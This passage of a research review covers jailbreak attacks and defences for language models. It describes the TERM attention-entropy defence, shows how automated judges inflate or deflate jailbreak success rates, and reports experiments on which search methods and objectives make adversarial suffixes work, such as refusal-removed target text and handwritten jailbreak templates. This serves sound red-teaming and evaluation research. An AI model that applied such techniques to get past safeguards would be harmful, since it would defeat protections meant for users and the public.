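TERM, a defence that Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *TERM*, changes activations while the model is running and uses no refusal direction. It monitors how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. If the model gives $K$ tokens the shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$ of its attention, the spread is

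$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i.$$

With four tokens, equal attention to all of them gives 1, an even split between two gives 0.5, and attention to only one gives 0. TERM measures this spread for the prompt and watches for lasting increases during the answer. It summarises them as a number $C$ between 0 and 1, which controls how much one layer can change the activations of recent tokens:

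$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \omega\, u^{(\ell)}, \qquad \omega = \max(-1,\; 1 - \beta C).$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the response. With $\beta = 2$, a value of $C = 0.25$ halves the layer's contribution, and $C = 0.75$ halves it and reverses its sign.

Dang and colleagues tested TERM against seven kinds of jailbreak and measured how often models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. AdaSteer was the strongest of the seven other defences they tested.

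| Model | Attacks stopped: no defence | AdaSteer | TERM | Harmless requests refused: no defence | AdaSteer | TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.14% | 91.86% | 97.00% | 5.60% | 2.13% | 1.43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.43% | 91.71% | 98.43% | 5.00% | 8.90% | 0.60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.29% | 85.86% | 89.29% | 13.73% | 7.20% | 6.77% |

TERM stopped the most attacks on average and refused the fewest harmless requests on all three models. With TERM, the Llama model ran at 94.3% of its undefended speed. When TERM did not compare the answer with the prompt's own level of attention, the Llama model refused 77.83% of the harmless requests.

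Results on other models were more mixed. On Qwen3-8B, TERM only slightly increased the share of attacks stopped, from 66.71% to 68.43%. On Gemma3-4B, the share rose from 42.71% to 63.29%, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 8.67% to 11.74%.

It is also unclear why spread-out attention should indicate a jailbreak. Dang and colleagues chose which layer to monitor by finding where this measure best separated harmful requests from school mathematics problems, but the two differ in much more than harmfulness. Still, the low refusal rates on harmless but dangerous-sounding requests suggest that TERM isn't just reacting to the subject. Activations also moved towards the refusal direction on harmful prompts and away from it on harmless ones.

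Dang and colleagues leave attacks designed specifically against TERM, the kind that defeated JBShield, to future work.

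## How far the success rates can be trusted and compared

Nearly every success rate in this literature depends on an automated judge, and some attacks also use the judge during the search. The Semantic Representation Attack relies on the judge most, since Lian and colleagues use HarmBench's judge both to stop the search and to compute the success rate. If the judge wrongly accepts an answer, the search ends and the answer counts as a success.

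### How errors build up during a search

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a failed answer with probability $e$, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false success among $n$ failed answers is

$$1 - (1 - e)^n.$$

Suppose $e$, the chance that the judge wrongly counts an answer as a success, is 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one false success is then 22% after 2,500 tries, the limit for SRA+, and 92% after 25,000 tries, the limit for the original version. The measured success rate could therefore be high against a model that never complied, even with a judge that hardly ever errs.

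The judge's errors are probably not independent, because the variants of a request differ by only a few words and many of the answers will be nearly identical refusals. If all the errors fell on 1% of the requests, and the judge accepted 1 in 100 failed answers to those requests, the average error rate would still be 1 in 10,000. But even an unlimited search would then produce false successes for only 1% of requests.

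The results on Llama 3.1 8B, where the original attack failed on 55% of requests, put a rough upper limit on how often a try was wrongly counted as a success. If the failed searches used all 25,000 tries, and errors were independent and equally likely for every request, the error rate can't have been much above 1 in 42,000 tries, because a higher rate would have produced false successes on more than the 45% of requests that succeeded. But an error rate of 1 in 42,000 would be enough to explain all of those successes. Lian and colleagues report that more tries raised the success rate above 80%, which could happen whether or not the extra successes were real.

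### Three replies

Lian and colleagues defend their judge by citing its 93.19% agreement with human labels. That figure comes from HarmBench's own evaluation, so it doesn't cover the answers their attack produced. It also combines errors from wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers into one number, but only wrong acceptances inflate a success rate. The attack's search selects for wrong acceptances because it discards every answer the judge rejects and keeps the first one it accepts. The check for stock refusal phrases that Lian and colleagues added in 2026 removes obvious refusals, but evasive or confused answers still reach the judge.

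They also argue that their prompts would not transfer so well if the search had merely exploited one judge. This is a good reply to concerns about chance errors, because a one-in-10,000 mistake is unlikely to happen again when a prompt gets a single try on a new model. It is a weaker reply to concerns about systematic errors. A prompt that makes one model write a parody may make another do the same, and a judge that mistakes the first parody for compliance will probably make the same mistake with the second.

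The most persuasive reply is that most successes needed far fewer than 25,000 tries. Let $s$ be the chance that a try produces a real success. The share of first acceptances that are real is then about

$$\frac{s}{s + e}.$$

If $e$ is 1 in 10,000, this share is 99.9% when one try in ten really works, but only 9% when one in 100,000 does. So the same judge can be reliable on a model that is easy to jailbreak but nearly useless on a resistant one.

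Lian and colleagues don't report how many tries each success took, but the length of the added text allows a rough estimate. The search tries at most 50 one-token additions before it moves on to two tokens. At the assumed error rate, 50 tries carry a 0.5% risk of a false success. Also testing all the two-token additions could take the total to 2,550 tries and the risk to 22.5%. On Starling 7B, successful additions averaged 1.34 tokens, so most of them probably came within the first 50 tries. The published lengths cover ten models with perfect scores but not Llama 2, Llama 3.1 or R2D2, which resisted the original attack. Chance errors are therefore less of a concern for the 100% success rate on Starling than for the 45% on Llama 3.1.

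### When the added words change the request

An attack that adds words to a request can also change its meaning. Suppose a model is trained to refuse cooking questions, and an attacker adds "in a way that could never work" to "Tell me how to boil an egg". If the model suggests putting the egg in the freezer, it has answered the new request but not the original one.

Lian and colleagues give the judge only the original request. This is sensible, because a judge given the full prompt might accept an answer to the changed request. But it helps only if the judge detects that the answer no longer fits the original.

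In one published success, the original request asks Llama 3.1 8B to explain that cigarettes are healthy and don't cause cancer, and the added words tell the model that it is being sarcastic. The model responds mockingly, promising "totally-not-at-all-made-up" information, praising cigarettes as a health food and joking that smokers are poisoning themselves. Lian and colleagues present this response as an endorsement of smoking.

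Almost any reader would understand the text to mean the opposite of what it says, although it literally makes the requested claims and someone could quote parts of it out of context. The answer therefore fails as persuasive misinformation, which is presumably what the HarmBench request was meant to elicit. The model may also have behaved acceptably, since satire about smoking is a reasonable response to a request for sarcasm.

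Two other printed examples are doubtful. DeepSeek R1 8B received the same request with an unfinished phrase at the end. The output shown is the model's reasoning before its answer, and it includes a statement that the claim about cancer is untrue. The other example is a request for a disguised version of some malicious code, with added words requesting an explanation. Llama 3.1's output begins with a refusal to help with malware, then lists general techniques and introduces an example. HarmBench's judge should require actual code for a request like this, so the explanation alone would not be enough.

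A few examples can't show how often this happens, and Lian and colleagues report no human review of the answers their attack produced. Other attacks have a similar problem. GCG, for example, produced many off-topic answers on Gemma-2. But a search that tries natural extensions until one passes the judge seems especially likely to find extensions that make the request harmless.

### Audits of judges

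In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested HarmBench's judge on 596 answers from its own validation set. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao took the majority view as correct. Gao also tested three small general-purpose models instructed to act as judges.

In the table, precision is the share of a judge's accepted answers that people also accepted, and recall is the share of human-accepted answers that the judge also accepted. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures and shows the success rate each judge would give for the same 596 answers.

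| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench's judge | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The success rate ranges from 3% to 53% for the same attack and the same answers. Gao did not tune the instructions for the general-purpose models, so better wording might have improved their recall.

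HarmBench's judge accepted about 52 (16%) of the 326 answers that people had rejected. We can't put this figure into the formula for repeated tries, because a search on a resistant model produces mostly plain refusals, which are much easier to judge. But it shows that the judge makes many mistakes on more varied answers.

Gao recommends correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. This can go badly wrong, because precision depends on how often the attack really works. If $\pi$ is the true success rate, $r$ the judge's recall and $f$ the share of failed answers it accepts, then

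$$\text{reported rate} = r\pi + f(1 - \pi).$$

With $r = 0.974$ and $f = 0.16$, a true rate of 10% produces a reported rate of 24%, which Gao's correction reduces only to 20%. A true rate of 90% produces a reported rate of 89%, which the correction reduces to 75%. Solving the equation for $\pi$ avoids these errors unless the same judge guided the search, because $f$ is then no longer the rate measured on the validation set.

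In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers. The first set has 400 answers from four models under five attacks, including GCG. The second has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini and is harder to judge because it leaves out explicit refusals. HarmBench's judge uses its own trained model. Mu ran the other five on the same language model to compare their methods.

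A judge called JADES did best on both sets, with accuracies of 92.3% and 95.2%. It wrongly accepted 5.8% of the failed answers in the first set and 3.9% in the second. HarmBench's judge had an accuracy of 88.3% on the first set, below the 93.19% that Lian and colleagues cite. A judge can have high accuracy even if many of the answers it accepts are failures. JailbreakBench's judge was right about 85.5% of the answers in the second set, but more than a third of those it accepted were failures. Only 73 of the 330 answers were real successes, so correct rejections accounted for most of its accuracy.

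Even JADES would be risky to use for deciding when to stop a search. If it wrongly accepts 3.9% of failed answers that aren't refusals, and its errors are independent, it has a 55% chance of accepting at least one of 20 such answers. A search through thousands of prompts could easily produce that many.

Judges can also make attacks look weaker than they are. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined three automated evaluators and compared their results with human labels for 600 answers. The combined evaluators counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, used one judge to build the test cases and another to score the final results. When people checked samples of their verdicts, the two judges were right 94% and 98% of the time, but every mistake counted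 a failed attack as a success.

A judge that is accurate on one set of answers may be less accurate on another. According to Gao, *Know Thy Judge* (2025) showed that changes in style and extra text at the start of an answer can mislead safety judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy fell when the attack, the model or the data changed. New attacks are a particular concern because they may produce kinds of answers that a judge's developers never tested it on.

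### Compliance and usefulness

HarmBench's judge counts any clear attempt as a success, but several newer judges also measure how much the answer would help with the harmful request. StrongREJECT scores refusals as zero and rates other answers on how specific and convincing they are. JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of an answer, then checks whether they match the harmful intent and are complete enough.

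JADES divides a request into smaller questions and gives each one a weight. For boiling an egg, these might be how to heat the water, how long to cook the egg and how to cool it, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. An answer that explains the heating fully, leaves out the time and half explains the cooling would score

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.35.$$

This score is above JADES's threshold of 0.25 for a yes-or-no verdict, so the answer counts as a success. With three categories, JADES requires 0.75 for a full success, so the same answer would be only a partial success. Mu also counted partial successes as successes in the main comparison, so even the best accuracy figures don't show how well a judge recognises a fully useful answer.

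The sarcastic text about smoking should lose points under StrongREJECT because it isn't convincing. But an answer can be specific and convincing and still be wrong, like instructions to boil an egg for two hours. The scoring steps that Mu describes don't include checking facts, and for many harmful requests, only an expert could tell whether the answer would work.

### Why published rates don't form a ranking

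The same attack on the same model gets very different scores in different studies. For GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zhu and colleagues measured a success rate of 13.0%, Geisler and colleagues 32%, and Xiao and colleagues 43.7%. They used different requests, search settings and judges. A new attack with a 50% success rate could therefore look like a large or small improvement, depending on which baseline its developers chose.

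The number of attempts affects the success rate just as much, whether those attempts are repeated answers to one prompt or thousands of different prompts. The mix of requests can even reverse the ranking of two attacks, as it did for the Semantic Representation Attack and TAP on GPT-4 Turbo.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) note in *TROPT* that developers of new attacks often test a new search method together with a new objective, so it is unclear which one caused any improvement. They built software that separates the model, search method, objective and input, so researchers can change one and keep the others fixed.

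An initial comparison tested 14 search methods that all targeted a fixed affirmative opening. Each had the same compute limit and attacked four models with 15 requests, starting from three random suffixes for each. PAL, a variant of GCG with small changes to how it samples candidate tokens, ranked first and did significantly better than GCG. A version of PAL that replaced the gradient with random numbers did about as well as GCG. A modest change to the search can therefore produce a gain that researchers might otherwise attribute to a new target.

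Search methods that reached a lower loss also tended to produce more harmful answers, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This is some evidence in favour of the fixed-opening target, even though its loss ignores most of the answer.

### Changing only the objective or the setup

In a second experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the search method fixed and tested eight additions from earlier attacks, one at a time. They attacked Gemma-3-12B with 15 requests from ClearHarm, a collection of harmful requests, again with three random starts for each. They then added each finished suffix to 100 new requests and averaged the scores that a version of StrongREJECT, which had not guided the search, gave the answers. The final score therefore measures how well a suffix works on requests other than the one used to find it.

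The table compares each addition's median score with that of the basic attack, which targets an affirmative opening.

| Addition | Median score |
|---|---|
| Loss that pushes target tokens above their rivals by a margin | Slightly lower |
| Loss that ignores target tokens once they are likely | Lower |
| Extra reward for drawing the model's attention to the suffix | Slightly lower |
| Extra penalty on the refusal direction | Slightly higher |
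| Target text written by a model with refusal removed | More than 1.5 times as high |
| Target token probabilities from the same altered model | More than 1.5 times as high |
| Search that starts from a handwritten jailbreak | More than twice as high, but more variable |
| Handwritten jailbreak template around the request | Highest, with every suffix above 60% |

Optimisation contributed little to the handwritten template's success. With a suffix of repeated exclamation marks, the template scored 72%, compared with 2% for the same suffix alone. Optimising the suffix added at most about six points to the average. Without the exclamation-mark control, readers would have attributed the template's effect to optimisation.

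Both targets from the altered model depend on the refusal direction. The model's developers had made it by removing that direction from a copy of Gemma, which then answered harmful requests. Ben-Tov and Sharif used the start of its answers in place of the usual affirmative opening. The refusal direction thus helped much more as a source of better target text than as a penalty during the search. But the penalty was added to the fixed-opening loss, so the result doesn't show how well an activation target would work alone.

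The finding fits AdvPrefix's main result, that a text target works much better when it suits the model. It also weakens one argument for a generic opening, Zou and colleagues' worry that targeting a specific answer would tie a suffix to one request. Suffixes that targeted the start of a specific answer worked better on new requests. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised each suffix on ten requests at once, the advantage grew to about 2.9 times the median of the basic attack.

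The other target from the altered model, its token probabilities, rewards several wordings. Suppose the altered model starts its egg instructions with "Place" 60% of the time and "Put" 40% of the time. A target text can contain only one of these words in that position, while a target based on probabilities rewards both in proportion. This is a small step towards targeting meaning, but both versions brought broadly similar gains. Most of the benefit may have come from using the model's own way of answering, and allowing alternatives may have added little. One model and 15 requests are too few to be sure.

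None of the eight additions uses a judge's verdict on the whole answer as a reward, so the experiment doesn't test the central idea behind REINFORCE. Researchers could test it within the same framework, because the software includes an objective based on a judge's score.

### A test that would isolate the target

A fair test would use one search method with several targets: the usual opening, an opening that suits the model, a judge's score for the whole answer, and the refusal direction. Every version would get the same requests, starting prompts, stopping rule and amount of computation, including what the judge uses. Without a shared stopping rule, a version that tests answers along the way would have an advantage over one that returns only its final prompt.

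Existing studies each lack a control needed for a fair comparison. Geisler and colleagues changed the target within GCG, but used the same judge to guide the search and score the results. Wu and colleagues kept the search fixed, but compared their harmfulness score with a poor opening phrase. When an attack adds natural words, researchers should also try the unchanged request as many times as the attack, both alone and with random likely words added.

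Each search should end with one prompt per request. Researchers would then draw new answers from the model and score them with a judge not used in the search. Running the original judge again on the same answer would only repeat its mistake. If a search had a 92% chance of ending in a false success, and the new judge wrongly accepted 5.8% of those answers, the chance of a false success passing both judges would be about 5%. The real figure could be higher, because an answer that misleads one judge may well mislead another. Still, a second judge can make a large difference, as it did in Geisler and colleagues' experiments with PGD.

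People would also need to read a sample of the answers without knowing which target produced them. The sample should include answers the judges rejected as well as those they accepted, since judges can miss real successes. Readers should see the original request and decide separately whether the answer complies with it and whether it would be useful.

The test would need many requests. If two targets both succeed about half the time, chance can easily produce a gap of 14 percentage points with 100 requests per target, or 8 points with 300. Using the same requests for every target should reduce the gap expected from chance, but many of the differences reported so far would still be too small to show which target is better.
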